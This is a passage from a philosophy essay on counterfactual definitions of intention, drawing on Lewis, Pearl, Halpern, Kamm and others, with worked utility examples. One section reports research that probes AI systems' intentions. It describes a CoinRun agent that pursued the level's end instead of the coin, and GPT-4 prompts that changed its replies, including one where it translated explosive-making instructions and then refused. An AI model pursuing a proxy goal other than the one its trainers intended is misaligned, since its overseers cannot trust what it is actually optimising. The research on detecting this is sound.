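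Lewis's own solution is to consider a range of changes instead of one. On his later view, one event influences another if varying whether, when and how the first occurs would vary whether, when or how the second occurs. We could apply this by varying the woman's intention. If she intends to buy bread, she goes to a different shelf. If she intends to post a letter, she turns left at the corner, and if she doesn't intend to go out, she stays in. Her behaviour follows her intention closely, even though one substitute would have taken her to the same shop. This seems good evidence that the intention guided the walk. But it replaces a single counterfactual with a pattern of them, and Lewis says only that the changes should form a substantial range and not be too distant from what actually happened. It also doesn't solve the problem of the puddle, since her intention to keep her shoes dry influenced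 the walk too.

### Lewis's worlds and Pearl's interventions

We can also ask Pearl's version of the question by setting the intention to 0 in a structural causal model. This doesn't avoid the problem of substitutes. *The Non-Occurrence of Events* argues that the difficulty of saying what it is for an event not to occur also arises, in a different form, for accounts of causation that use interventions. A model does make it easier to see what we are assuming, however. Here is one for the trip to the shop:

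- MilkAim = NoMilk
- BreadAim = 1 if NoBread = 1 and MilkAim = 0, and otherwise 0
- Walk = 1 if MilkAim = 1 or BreadAim = 1, and otherwise 0

The background factors NoMilk and NoBread are both 1, so the woman actually intends to buy milk, doesn't intend to buy bread, and walks to the shop. Under do(MilkAim = 0), there is still no milk in the house, so the intervention rules out backtracking, as Lewis's small miracle does. But BreadAim becomes 1 and she still walks to the shop, so the intention counterfactual is false. If we also hold BreadAim at its actual value with do(MilkAim = 0, BreadAim = 0), she stays at home. This intervention corresponds to clean excision.

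In simple cases like this, the two theories agree. David Galles and Judea Pearl claimed in 1998 that causal models without loops place no restrictions on counterfactuals beyond those in Lewis's framework. Halpern (2011), in *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures*, finds a mistake in their argument but proves a version of the claim. He treats each assignment of values to the variables as a possible world. The closest world where MilkAim = 0 is then the one the equations give after the intervention, in which she goes for bread. Every loop-free model corresponds in this way to a Lewis-style ordering of worlds that makes the same counterfactuals true, provided their antecedents set particular variables to particular values. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) uses this correspondence to extend a definition of causation from causal models to Lewis's worlds.

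The agreement arises partly because Halpern chooses the ordering to fit the equations. Lewis wanted to explain causation in terms of counterfactuals, so he needed an account of similarity that didn't already mention causes. Pearl starts with equations that represent what depends on what. If we are unsure whether the woman would have gone for bread, we can't use Pearl's method to find out until we have written an equation for BreadAim.

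The theories can also disagree about chance events. Suppose that just after the point at which the miracle would remove the woman's intention to boil water, a friend tosses a coin to decide whether to visit. It lands tails and he stays at home. Had it landed heads, the woman would have lit the stove to make him tea. The coin doesn't depend on her intention, so a causal model keeps it at tails and the stove stays off. But if the toss is truly random and approximate similarity doesn't count, Lewis's priorities make a world where it lands heads just as close as one where it lands tails. She lights the stove in the heads world, so the intention counterfactual is false. The causal model seems to give the better answer. Philosophers call these examples Morgenbesser cases, after Sidney Morgenbesser. Lewis admitted that he didn't know why approximate similarity sometimes seems to matter.

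Lewis also allows ties for the closest world. If the woman goes for bread in one of the closest worlds and stays at home in another, it is false that she would have gone and also false that she would have stayed. A loop-free causal model with fixed background factors always gives a single answer, which may suggest more certainty about what she would have done than we have.

In models with loops, the correspondence can fail completely. Halpern describes three variables in a circle, where setting any one of them to 1 makes the next one 1 and the one after that 0. No ordering of worlds can produce this pattern. Take a closest world in which at least one variable is 1, and suppose the first is 1 there. This is also a closest world in which the first is 1, so the second is 1 and the third is 0. But then it is also a closest world in which the second is 1, so the third must be 1, which is a contradiction.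 The same argument works if we start with either of the others. Halpern knows of no interesting real situation with this structure, and, as we saw with the heating model, the intention counterfactual doesn't need a loop.

For intentions, the most important difference between Lewis's and Pearl's theories is how they deal with "or". Suppose we replace the two aims with one variable, Aim, whose value can be milk, bread or nothing. Not intending to buy milk then means that Aim is bread or nothing. On Lewis's theory, we can look for the closest world where Aim has either value. Pearl's interventions set a variable to one definite value, so "not milk" doesn't yet specify an intervention. Lassiter's *Complex antecedents and probabilities in causal counterfactuals* treats what antecedents leave open as a very general issue for theories based on interventions.

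Philosophers have proposed several ways to extend Pearl's theory to antecedents containing "or". Briggs notes that some, including Briggs's own from 2012, have a different logic from Lewis's, while one by Franz Huber has the same logic. *Interventionist counterfactuals and the nearness of worlds* explains that in Briggs's version, we can't always infer Q from P and P □→ Q when Q is itself a counterfactual. This doesn't affect the intention counterfactual, because its second half, "she would not have done A", is not itself a counterfactual. But none of these logics determines whether this woman, with no thought of milk, would have gone for bread or stayed at home. That depends on what she is like and what else she needs.

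## Is removing the intention the same as removing the effect?

It is often much easier to change the effect someone is after than to remove only her intention. To find out why a woman puts coins in a coffee machine, we can empty the machine, or leave free coffee beside it, and see whether she still pays. But these experiments test different conditionals:

- Intention counterfactual: had she not intended to get coffee, she would not have paid.
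- Removed-effect counterfactual: had paying not led to coffee, she would not have paid.
- Supplied-effect counterfactual: had she been going to get coffee whatever she did, she would not have paid.

In a passage from section 22 of *Intention* that Compagno quotes, Anscombe mentions two ways of contradicting a person who does P in order to bring about Q. We can say "But Q won't happen, even if you do P", or that "it will happen whether you do P or not". Both remarks are about whether the effect will happen, and both give the person a reason to give up the intention, but neither is about what the person would do without it.

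Compagno defines purpose with the intention counterfactual but tests it with the other two. To find out whether people light fires for heat, he suggests watching them in summer, when their rooms are already warm. To explain why people smoke, he supposes that cigarettes no longer give pleasure. He claims that the fireplace test and a similar one for light are together enough to prove that someone who doesn't want heat doesn't light a fire. But people in a warm room in July still want to be warm, and they leave the fire unlit because they already are.

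We can see the difference in what people do next. If the woman at the coffee machine loses her intention to get coffee, she walks past. If she learns that the machine is empty, she still wants coffee and may try the café across the road. If someone hands her a cup, she drinks it. She keeps her coin in all three cases, so we can't tell them apart by recording only whether she pays.

### The coffee machine

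In Compagno's example, putting a coin in a coffee machine produces coffee, makes the buyer poorer and wastes some water and electricity. He gives no numbers, but a few make the comparison clearer. Suppose the coin costs the buyer 1, the coffee is worth 3 to her, and the wasted water bothers her enough to subtract 0.1. Paying is then worth 3 − 1 − 0.1 = 1.9, and not paying is worth 0. Suppose also that an empty machine still runs the water and that she has no use for a second cup.

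| What she believes | Value of paying | Value of not paying | Does she pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine works normally | 1.9 | 0 | Yes |
| No coffee will come out | −1.1 | 0 | No |
| She will get a free coffee either way | 1.9 | 3 | No |
| The machine wastes no water | 2 | 0 | Yes |
| The water will go to waste either way | 1.9 | −0.1 | Yes |

Both effect counterfactuals are true of the coffee and false of the waste, as they should be. They agree here because removing the coffee takes 3 from the value of paying, while supplying it adds 3 to the value of not paying. Either way, her gain from paying falls from 1.9 to −1.1.

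The two counterfactuals can disagree when it matters how the effect comes about. Suppose a hiker climbs a path to reach the summit. She wouldn't take the path if it didn't lead there, so the removed-effect counterfactual is true. But the supplied-effect counterfactual is false, because she wants to get there on foot and might still climb even if a helicopter were going to take her to the summit whatever she did. A thermostat shows the opposite pattern. It leaves the boiler off if the sun already keeps the room warm, but if someone disconnects the radiators, it still switches the boiler on, even though this no longer heats the room.

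Suppose someone secretly breaks the coffee machine overnight. In the morning the woman pays as usual and gets nothing. She paid even though paying didn't lead to coffee, so the removed-effect counterfactual is false. But she paid in order to get coffee. Similarly, if a colleague has already left a cup on her desk and she doesn't know, she will still pay, so the supplied-effect counterfactual is false. The intention counterfactual is true in both cases, because without the intention to get coffee she would have kept her coin.

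An effect test therefore has to change what the agent believes. Anscombe's two remarks could do this, since we make them to the agent herself. A sign reading "out of order" might not be enough. If the woman gives the machine a probability p of working, paying is worth 3p − 1.1, which is positive when p is above about 0.37. She will still pay unless the sign makes her at least 63% sure that the machine is broken. Compagno and Zennaro avoid this problem by assuming that the agent knows the true causal graph, so their theory does not cover a secretly broken machine.

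### Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) turns calculations like these into a definition. It describes an agent by the causal models and background conditions she considers possible, the probability she gives each, and the utility she assigns to each possible outcome. The expected utility of an act a, written EU(a), is the average utility of its results, weighted by her probabilities, so a fault she doesn't suspect has no effect on it.

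On their definition, she does a intentionally if she had an alternative and no alternative has a higher expected utility. To work out which effects she was after, they ask what she would do if she could have some of the effects without the act. Let O be a set of variables, and let EU(a′, Oₐ) be the expected utility of doing a′ instead, with the variables in O held at the values that a would have given them. She intends to affect O by doing a if O is part of some set O′ that meets two conditions:

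- EU(a) ≤ EU(a′, O′ₐ) for at least one a′ in a chosen "reference set" of alternatives.
- For every smaller set O* contained in O′, EU(a) > EU(a′, O*ₐ) for every a′ in the reference set.

For the coffee machine, EU(pay) is 1.9. If we hold the coffee fixed, not paying is worth 3, so the coffee meets the first condition. It also meets the second, because with nothing held fixed, not paying is worth 0. Holding only the waste fixed makes not paying worth −0.1. Holding both fixed makes it worth 2.9, but the coffee alone was enough, so the waste is not part of any minimal set. The woman intends to affect the coffee and not the waste.

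She intends to *bring about* a particular value of O if she intends to affect O, thinks that action a could lead to that value, and expects no other possible value to be better. By the last requirement, a surgeon whose risky operation kills the patient didn't intend the death, even though he intended to affect whether the patient lived.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also give an informal version, in which someone intends an outcome if he would not have acted in a case where the act had "no impact" on whether it occurred. Compagno quotes this as a restatement of his own counterfactual, although it concerns effects rather than wants. It is also ambiguous, because an act can have no impact on an outcome that never happens or on one that happens anyway. Their example of a man who plants a bomb to kill his cousin includes both possibilities, since the cousin might be wearing a bomb-proof vest or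 might be about to die of a heart attack. The formula fits only the heart attack, because it keeps the effect and changes the act, which makes it a version of the supplied-effect counterfactual.

So if we read the informal version as removing the effect, it doesn't match the formula. The difference doesn't matter in the coffee example, but it does in the hiker example. If we remove the effect, we conclude that she climbs to reach the summit. The formula implies that she doesn't, unless the model also has a variable for reaching the summit on foot and we take that to be her goal.

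The minimal set is meant to handle agents with several reasons. In a second version of the bomb example, Louis wants both his cousin Rufus and Rufus's lunch companion Sibella to die. Each death is worth 50 to him, and going to jail is worth −200. If the chance of jail is one in ten, planting the bomb is worth 100 − 20 = 80. If Rufus were wearing the vest, the bomb would still be worth 30 and Louis would plant it. If Rufus were about to die anyway, planting it would be worth 80 and doing nothing only 50, so he would still plant it. The same goes for Sibella. Taken one at a time, neither death seems to be a purpose. But if both were going to die anyway, doing nothing would be worth 100, and Louis would not plant the bomb. The two deaths together form a minimal set, so Louis intends both.

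The same requirement gives the wrong answer for a student who studies to get both good grades and a job. Studying has a utility of −1 for her, the grades are worth 10, and they lead to a job worth another 10. If the grades were certain, the job would be too, and she wouldn't need to study. The grades are enough by themselves, so the definition implies that she doesn't study to get a job. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner fix this by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment the grades give her. They accept that what an agent intends depends on which variables the model contains.

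Which effects the definition counts as intended also depends on the reference set, the alternatives with which a choice is compared. Their philanthropist, Daniel, can fund five schools and four clinics, or two schools and five clinics. Each school or clinic is worth 1 to him, and each programme has an overhead of 1. He chooses the first, which is worth 8. If he were going to get the five schools anyway, the second programme would be worth 5 + 5 − 1 = 9, more than the first, so the definition implies that he intends only the schools. If we compare his choice only with doing nothing, the definition implies that he intends both the schools and the clinics. That seems a better description of what he is doing, but we get it only by choosing that comparison.

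### Subjective and behavioural intention

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) builds on this definition. Its informal version clearly supplies the effect: an agent intends an outcome if another action would be just as good once it was guaranteed to cause the same outcome. For example, Alice intends to make her plants grow when she waters them, because she wouldn't bother if they were going to grow anyway.

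The full version concerns policies. A policy is a rule that determines the agent's act from what she observes. A setting is a complete assignment of values to the background factors. On the subjective definition, an agent with policy π intentionally causes the outcomes of O in setting e if:

1. There is a set of variables Y that includes O, and for each variable in Y there is a set of settings. For every variable in O, that set includes e.
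2. Some alternative policy in the reference set would have at least as much expected utility as π actually has, if each variable in Y kept the value π gives it in that variable's settings.
3. No smaller choice of Y or of the settings meets condition 2.

The settings exclude lucky outcomes. Suppose a video app's algorithm gets utility when its user keeps watching, and gets the most when the user happens to fall asleep with the app on. The algorithm can't make anyone fall asleep, but Ward and colleagues show that it still intends this outcome on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, because no possible outcome is better. On Ward and colleagues' definition, it intends the user to watch only in settings where its policy makes a difference. They also prove more generally that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, the agent's decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's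 own model of the world.

The subjective definition requires us to know the agent's beliefs and utilities, and utilities are hard to infer from behaviour. The behavioural definition requires neither. Let M be a model of the agent's environment, and let Γ(M) be the policy she would adopt in it. Let M′ be the same environment with the outcomes in Y guaranteed in their settings. She behaviourally intends the outcomes of O in e if, for some minimal Y and settings of the kind just described, Γ(M) ≠ Γ(M′), that is, if guaranteeing the outcomes in Y would change her policy.

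The two definitions are equivalent if the agent is "robustly optimal", meaning that she maximises expected utility however we alter the environment, and if she chooses π over the alternative policy only when π has strictly higher utility. Suppose the woman stops paying when coffee is guaranteed. Because she is optimal, not paying must now be at least as good as paying, as the subjective definition requires. Conversely, if not paying becomes better, she will stop because she is optimal, and if the two are equal, she will stop because she pays only when paying is strictly better.

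The behavioural definition takes its idea of an agent from *Discovering Agents* (Zachary Kenton and colleagues, 2022), which defines agents as systems that would adapt if their actions had different effects. This excludes an ordinary thermostat. If someone replumbed the house so that the boiler cooled the rooms, the thermostat would still switch the boiler on whenever the rooms were cold, whereas a person would soon stop doing so. Kenton's definition covers whether something is an agent, while Ward's covers which outcomes an agent intends.

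Compagno and Zennaro extend their loop objection to Ward's approach, but it doesn't seem to apply. Ward's models by definition have no loops, and they have no variable for the intention. In these models, an intention is a fact about which policy the agent would prefer, or adopt, if certain outcomes were guaranteed.

### Tests on AI systems

Ward and colleagues apply the behavioural definition to two kinds of AI system. One is a program that learned to play CoinRun, a video game whose player has to reach a coin. They reinterpreted earlier experiments rather than running their own. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers put it directly in front of the program instead, the program ignored it and carried on to the end. Guaranteeing the coin didn't change the program's policy, so getting the coin was not what it intended, or at least was not a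 sufficient reason for what it did. Another program, which had trained with coins in many places, did change course to collect them, so on the behavioural definition it intended to get the coin.

They gave the language model GPT-4 a prompt, added words that guaranteed some outcome, and checked whether the meaning of its reply changed. When a user said he thought he was having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 advised him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When the prompt also said that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended chewing a 325-milligram tablet if he wasn't allergic. They take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get him to seek help.

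In another test, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit, but stopped if the user had already mentioned bananas and continued if the user had mentioned apples instead. When they also told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey", it first tried to get the user to say "monkey". This suggests that the test can detect means as well as final goals.

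The last test shows how supplying an effect can give a misleading result. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the definition implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach him to make explosives. Ward and colleagues consider two other explanations. The added sentence may have made GPT-4 recognise what the instructions were for, or it may have made avoiding harm matter more than being helpful. In either case, the sentence did more than guarantee that the user knew how to make C-4. Similarly, a sign offering free coffee might make the woman suspicious of the machine.

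These tests are only illustrations. Each GPT-4 result is a single exchange, so we don't know how often the model would reply that way, and a language model's reply can change for reasons unrelated to the guaranteed outcome. The tests also date from 2024, and much more capable models have since replaced GPT-4. Halpern and Friedenberg returned to the subject in *Intents in Actions* (2025), which Compagno and Zennaro cite on the need to consider an agent's beliefs. Compagno and Zennaro's own 2026 proposal uses simulated data about heaters and smokers, not language models.

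### Effects that are certain to happen

A man puts a bomb on his own plane to collect the insurance, knowing that it will kill everyone on board. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, applies two counterfactual definitions to this case, one by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner and an earlier one by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues. The man does not directly intend the deaths under either definition. As long as he got the money, he would plant the bomb even if the passengers were somehow going to survive, and also if they were going to die anyway.

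Lawyers classify this separately as oblique or indirect intent, which covers side effects that are almost certain to follow from what someone directly intends. Ashton extends both definitions to include it. This makes sense for deciding whether the man is guilty of murder, but the original verdict is correct for an account of purpose, because he didn't plant the bomb *in order to* kill the passengers. Ward and colleagues likewise confine their definition to direct intent. The deaths also count as a side effect under the philosopher Frances Kamm's Counterfactual Test, by which a harm is a side effect if the person would still have acted had it not followed.

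### Does the agent have to be rational?

Compagno objects that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner assume people maximise utility, and argues that we should find out what people are doing before we judge whether it is rational. Compagno and Zennaro add that people almost never act rationally. They want to be able to discover that someone smokes in order to damage her lungs, however strange that seems.

A utility function can represent strange goals. If someone wants lung damage, we give lung damage a positive utility. Maximising utility also doesn't mean acting morally, although Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do sometimes put the morally best option in the reference set. They assume that the agent maximises utility so that they can work out what the agent would have done if the effect had been guaranteed.

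The objection is stronger for people who act against their own preferences. Suppose the woman thinks a coffee is worth only 0.5 to her. Paying is then worth −0.6, but she can't resist and pays anyway. She is still paying in order to get coffee. On Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, she doesn't intend to get it, because not paying was already better with no outcome guaranteed, so no set containing the coffee can be minimal. They could reply that the coffee must have been worth more to her than she thought. That would save the definition, but then we could no longer describe her as weak-willed.

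Ward's behavioural definition doesn't have this problem. If the woman stops paying when she can have a free cup, she was paying in order to get coffee, whether or not it was a sensible purchase. Ward and colleagues need to assume she acts optimally only to prove that the behavioural and subjective definitions are equivalent. However, under the behavioural definition, anything that adapts may count as having intentions. Ward and colleagues accept this, and think the definition is more appropriate the better we can model a system as a rational agent.

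Compagno and Zennaro also idealise their agents by requiring each to maximise the probability of the state she is aiming at. People with ordinary purposes often don't. Suppose the coffee machine works 99% of the time, and another one next to it never fails but costs 2. With the coffee worth 3 again, the cheap machine is worth 2.97 − 1.1 = 1.87 to the woman and the reliable one only 3 − 2.1 = 0.9. She uses the cheap one, accepting a slightly lower chance of coffee, but coffee is still what she is paying for. Expected utility can represent this trade-off, whereas a rule that she must maximise her chance of coffee can't.

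## Does the counterfactual pick out all and only purposeful acts?

If the intention counterfactual defines purpose, it must be true of everyone who does A in order to bring about B, and false of everyone who does A for some other reason. Centring makes it false of anyone who does A without intending B. So if it is true of someone who does A for some other reason, she must have intended B, and her doing A must have depended on that intention in the wrong way.

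### By-products of an intention

A woman plans to propose to her girlfriend over dinner, and her hands tremble as she reads the menu. If she had not intended to propose, her hands would not have trembled, but they don't tremble in order to help her propose.

One answer is that trembling isn't something she does, and Compagno's counterfactual is only about acts. But the same intention can also lead to acts. Suppose that in the afternoon she phones her sister and tells her the plan. Phoning is a voluntary act, and she wouldn't have done it if she hadn't been going to propose. But she phoned because she was too excited to keep the news to herself, not in order to propose. Similarly, someone may buy travel insurance because she intends to go to Peru, but she doesn't buy it in order to go there.

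Final models also require B to be an effect of A. This excludes the insurance, which doesn't cause the trip to Peru, but it may not exclude the phone call. The woman knows that her sister will ask the next day how it went, and that this will make her less likely to lose her nerve. The call is then an act whose effect, the proposal, she both foresees and intends. She wouldn't have phoned without that intention, but she didn't phone in order to bring the proposal about.

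The removed-effect and supplied-effect counterfactuals get this case right. She would still have phoned if she had thought the call would make no difference to whether she proposed, or if she had been certain to propose either way. Her intention gives her a reason to do whatever will help her propose, but it is also news she can be excited about. Removing the intention removes both the reason and the news, whereas changing what the call would lead to leaves the news as it was. So the intention counterfactual isn't sufficient for purpose, even for ordinary acts by people in full control of themselves.

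### The nervous climber

The best-known problem case comes from a 1973 paper by Davidson, quoted in Di Nucci's *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* (2013). A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. He would have held on if he hadn't wanted to be rid of the man, but he didn't let go for that purpose.

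Davidson's climber never chooses to let go, so the example is a direct counterexample to the version of Compagno's counterfactual that uses "want". We can adapt it to the version that uses "intend" by supposing that the climber has decided to drop his partner at the next ledge, and that the decision shakes him so badly that he loses his grip now.

Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, because a suitable mental state causes a matching movement by the wrong route. Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, explains that in "basic" deviance the problem lies between the mental state and the movement. In other cases it lies between the movement and its result. For example, a man shoots at his enemy and misses, but the noise wakes a herd of wild pigs, which trample her to death. It's hard to say that he killed her intentionally, but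 he did fire in order to kill her and wouldn't have fired without that intention, so the counterfactual correctly counts the shot as purposeful.

If we say that the climber's slip, like the trembling, isn't an act, we need some way to tell a slip from an act. In a final model the analyst decides what counts as an act, and someone watching from below might well think the climber had opened his hand deliberately. Philosophers have proposed several ways to tell the difference.

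Harry Frankfurt proposed in 1978 that we act when our movements are under our guidance. His example is a driver coasting downhill who is happy with the car's speed and direction. The driver may never touch the wheel or the brake, but he is guiding the car because he is ready to correct its course if it swerves. The climber has no such control. Even if his partner had shouted that he had found a foothold, the climber couldn't have tightened his grip again. Guidance therefore adds a second counterfactual, that the agent would have corrected the movement if something had threatened to take it off course.

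Di Nucci defends this proposal and argues that all the deviant cases involve a lack of control. He rejects the alternative of including a more detailed plan in the agent's intention. We might say that the man with the gun intended to kill his enemy by hitting her in the chest, which excludes the pigs. But the bullet could strike her bulletproof vest and knock her onto a knife. If we add that he intended the bullet itself to kill her, someone could invent another accident. Di Nucci thinks we would end up with plans too detailed for anyone to have.

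Christopher Peacocke and John Bishop instead require the movement to be sensitive to what the agent intends. The climber's nerves would have produced the same sudden slip even if he had intended to let the rope out slowly, whereas if he had been letting go deliberately, a different intention would have produced a different movement. This resembles Lewis's later idea of influence, since the requirement covers a range of possible intentions rather than just the absence of one.

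Sensitivity isn't enough either, as Peacocke himself showed. *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* discusses his example of a neurophysiologist who reads a patient's intentions from her brain and stimulates her nerves to produce exactly the movements she intends. Her movements are as sensitive to her intentions as anyone's, but Peacocke denies that they are her actions. He therefore adds that the causal chain must not run through another person's intentions. The paper objects that this excludes too much. In Bishop's example, an assistant intentionally holds together two wires that connect a patient's nerves, yet the patient still seems to move her own arm.

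Bishop tries to separate the two cases by asking where the feedback goes. When we move an arm, signals about its position normally return to the brain, which uses them to correct the movement. His full account says that someone performs a basic intentional action when three conditions hold:

1. She has an intention to do it.
2. The intention causes matching behaviour through a mechanism that is sensitive to its content.
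3. If the mechanism involves feedback, the signal goes back to her own central mental processes, if it goes to anyone's.

The assistant doesn't interrupt the feedback, whereas the neurophysiologist receives it instead of the patient. But *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* points out that the neurophysiologist could pass the feedback on to her. All three conditions would then hold, even though he would still be the one moving her arm.

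None of these repairs completely defines action, but the neurophysiologist case is less of a problem for an account of purpose than the climber case. Suppose the patient intends to hail a taxi and the neurophysiologist raises her arm for her. We can reasonably doubt that she raised it, but her arm did go up in order to hail a taxi. The climber's hand didn't move in order to achieve anything. Guidance and sensitivity both explain this difference by adding more counterfactuals about the agent.

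Compagno instead argues that we understand actions through regular connections between means and ends, so it doesn't matter if our understanding fails in a few peculiar situations. He adds that a statistical model fitted to extreme outliers will often predict worse, so it is usually better to ignore past deviant behaviour when predicting future behaviour.

This is good advice for someone using records of a thousand climbers to study why they let go of ropes. But it doesn't defend a definition, because one clear counterexample refutes a definition, however rare the case. It also doesn't help with single cases, which Compagno wants his method to cover. One of his examples of a teleological question is "Did that person want to kill me by hitting me with his car?" A driver who wanted to kill someone, and whose foot slipped on the pedal because the thought horrified him, would be an outlier, but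 a court would still need to know that his foot had slipped. And the phone call to the sister isn't an outlier, since people often do things because of their plans without doing them to carry out those plans.

### Conditions that are not aims

Several philosophers had already used counterfactual questions to separate aims from side effects, usually by changing the effect rather than the intention. In *Morality and Consequences* (1981), Bennett asks whether the terror bomber and the tactical bomber would have been more willing to cancel the raid if they had expected it to kill no civilians. The terror bomber should answer yes and the tactical bomber no, but Bennett notices that their answers depend on what else we change in the imagined case.

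- If we change only the belief about deaths and whatever follows from it logically, the terror bomber still believes that his raid will lower morale. Both men answer no.
- If we also change everything that each man would infer from there being no deaths, the tactical bomber infers that his bombs must have missed the factory. Both men answer yes.
- If we change only what the deaths would have led to, the terror bomber expects no fall in morale, while the tactical bomber still expects to destroy the factory. The terror bomber answers yes and the tactical bomber no.

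The third reading amounts to applying the intervention do(Deaths = 0) to the bomber's causal model of the raid. This removes the arrow from the bombs to the deaths but keeps the arrow from the bombs to the factory's destruction.

The legal philosopher R. A. Duff proposes a second test, the "test of failure", in "Intention in Action", a chapter of his 1990 book *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*. On this test, an effect is intended if the action would have been a failure without it. Duff applies it to a man named Barrett, who exploded a bomb against a prison wall to free his friends and killed twelve people living nearby. The plan would not have failed if nobody had died, so Barrett didn't act in order to kill, although the court convicted him of murder.

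The test has to use the agent's beliefs at the time. *Intention in Action* gives the example of a man who writes to a woman called Pat, pretending to be a poor widow. Pat sees through the letter but sends him money anyway. Deceiving her was still one of his aims, because when he wrote the letter he believed that he would get nothing unless he deceived her. A test based on what actually happened would wrongly exclude that aim, since he got the money without deceiving her.

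Kamm (2025), in *Intention and Genocide*, states the Counterfactual Test more carefully. We suppose the act would not cause the outcome, and ask whether this would give the agent at least some reason not to do it, or to switch to another act that would cause the outcome. If so, she intended the outcome, and if not, she merely foresaw it.

Kamm then describes a case in which she thinks the test goes wrong. A state is considering whether to bomb a military facility, knowing that the bombs will also kill civilians. The bombing would be pointless if the community quickly rebuilt the facility, but grief over the deaths will prevent this. So if the state learned that no civilians would die, it would call off the bombing. The test implies that the state intends the deaths. Kamm thinks it bombs *because* the civilians will die, but not *in order* to kill them. She compares this to someone who goes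 on living because she will not be in pain. That person would not go on living otherwise, but she isn't living in order to avoid pain.

The intention counterfactual can't settle whether the planners intend the deaths, because we have to decide what they intend before we can evaluate it. If Kamm is right that they don't intend the deaths, the closest world where they don't intend them is the actual one, where they bomb, so the counterfactual is false, which fits her view. If she is wrong and the deaths are part of their plan, they wouldn't have bombed without intending them, so the counterfactual is true, which fits her critics' view.

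The supplied-effect counterfactual is more informative. Suppose the planners value putting the facility out of action for a year at 10 and a facility that the community quickly rebuilds at 0. They count the raid itself as a loss of 2 and the deaths as a loss of 1. Bombing is then worth 10 − 2 − 1 = 7. If the bombs killed nobody, it would be worth 0 − 2 = −2, so they would call it off. The table shows what happens if some of the effects are going to occur whatever the planners do.

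| What will happen anyway | Value of bombing | Value of not bombing | Do they bomb? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of it | 7 | 0 | Yes |
| The civilians will die | 7 | −1 | Yes |
| The facility will collapse | 7 | 0 | Yes |
| The civilians will die and the facility will collapse | 7 | 9 | No |
| The facility will be out of action for a year | 7 | 10 | No |

The planners would still bomb if the civilians were going to die anyway, so the deaths by themselves don't seem to be an aim. But they would also still bomb if the facility were going to collapse anyway, and its collapse surely is an aim. If our list of outcomes contains only the collapse and the deaths, both would have to be guaranteed without the bombing before the planners would call it off, so Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition implies that they intend both. If we replace the collapse with "out of action for a year", guaranteeing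 that outcome alone is enough to stop them, and the definition implies that they don't intend the deaths, even though we have changed only our description of what they achieve.

The shorter description omits the fact that the planners in the third row would bomb a facility that was about to collapse anyway, just to kill the civilians and delay the rebuilding. Kamm would agree that people like that intend the deaths. Her further test for identifying them is whether the planners would do something more to kill the civilians if they found them alive after the bombing and could do it easily, without risk and without being detected. If not, she concludes that the planners didn't intend the deaths when they bombed.

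Kamm's planners are willing to profit from the deaths but not to do anything extra to cause them, so they don't simply maximise the values in the table. If the facility were going to collapse anyway, they would leave it alone. The supplied-effect counterfactual therefore implies, as Kamm holds, that their aim is to destroy the facility.

Liao (2008), in *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect*, gives two reasons to doubt Kamm's distinction, both directed at her earlier work. The first concerns how she describes people's aims. He accepts that the distinction is plausible in her example of people who throw a party to have fun, but wouldn't throw it unless their guests were going to feel indebted and help clear up. The guests' feeling of indebtedness only stops the mess from spoiling the fun, and isn't a means to it.

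But Kamm also applies the distinction to a runaway trolley heading for five people. Someone can turn it onto a side track that loops back towards the five, but on which it will hit and kill one man and stop. Kamm holds that the aim is to stop the trolley from hitting the five from the front, and that the collision with the one man only prevents a new threat from behind. Liao replies that nobody would have such a peculiar aim. The person at the switch wants to keep the trolley from hitting the five at all, and hitting the one man is a means to that. Kamm's bombing case seems open to the same objection, since the planners want the facility to stay out of action and the deaths help keep it that way.

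Liao's second objection concerns the further test. At a party, your mortal enemy asks you to pass a tray of nuts, not knowing that it contains a kind he is deathly allergic to. You pass it, hoping that he will die, but if he decided not to eat any, you wouldn't try to kill him some other way. You still passed the nuts in order to kill him. So a person can have an aim without being willing to do anything extra for it. The planners' restraint therefore doesn't prove that they never intended the deaths, although a willingness to do something extra would be much better evidence that they did.

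### Two aims, each of them enough

The counterfactual can also be false of people who do act for the sake of B. In *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation*, Woodward (2006) describes an example that suits counterfactual theories of causation, in which Suzy throws a rock at a glass bottle, nobody else is waiting to throw one, and the bottle shatters. If someone else had thrown a rock at the same moment, the bottle would have shattered even without Suzy's throw. People often have two reasons for doing something, so this problem is at least as common with purposes.

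Suppose a woman drives to a service station to fill her tank and have a cold drink. The petrol and the drink are each worth 3 to her, and the time and trouble subtract 2, so the trip is worth 3 + 3 − 2 = 4. If she had not intended to get petrol, the trip would still have been worth 3 − 2 = 1 and she would still have gone. The same is true of the drink. The intention counterfactual is therefore false for both purposes, so the counterfactual account implies that she drove there for neither.

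Having two aims does not by itself make the counterfactual false. If the trip cost 5, it would be worth 1 with both aims and −2 with only one, so the counterfactual would be true of each. A final model can put a want tag on both the petrol and the drink, but when the trip costs 2, the counterfactual that is supposed to explain the tags is false of both.

*Intention in Action* redescribes the aim in a similar case. A man returns a lost wallet to get a reward, but he would have returned it even without one because he thinks people should return lost property. According to the chapter, he wants to get the reward *or* return the property, and he wouldn't have acted if he had wanted neither.

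This makes the counterfactual true but less precise. If the woman had gone only for petrol, it would also be true that she wouldn't have gone had she intended neither to get petrol nor to admire the car wash. We need to exclude the car wash, since it played no part in her going. We also want to say that the woman with two aims went for petrol and went for a drink, not just for one or the other.
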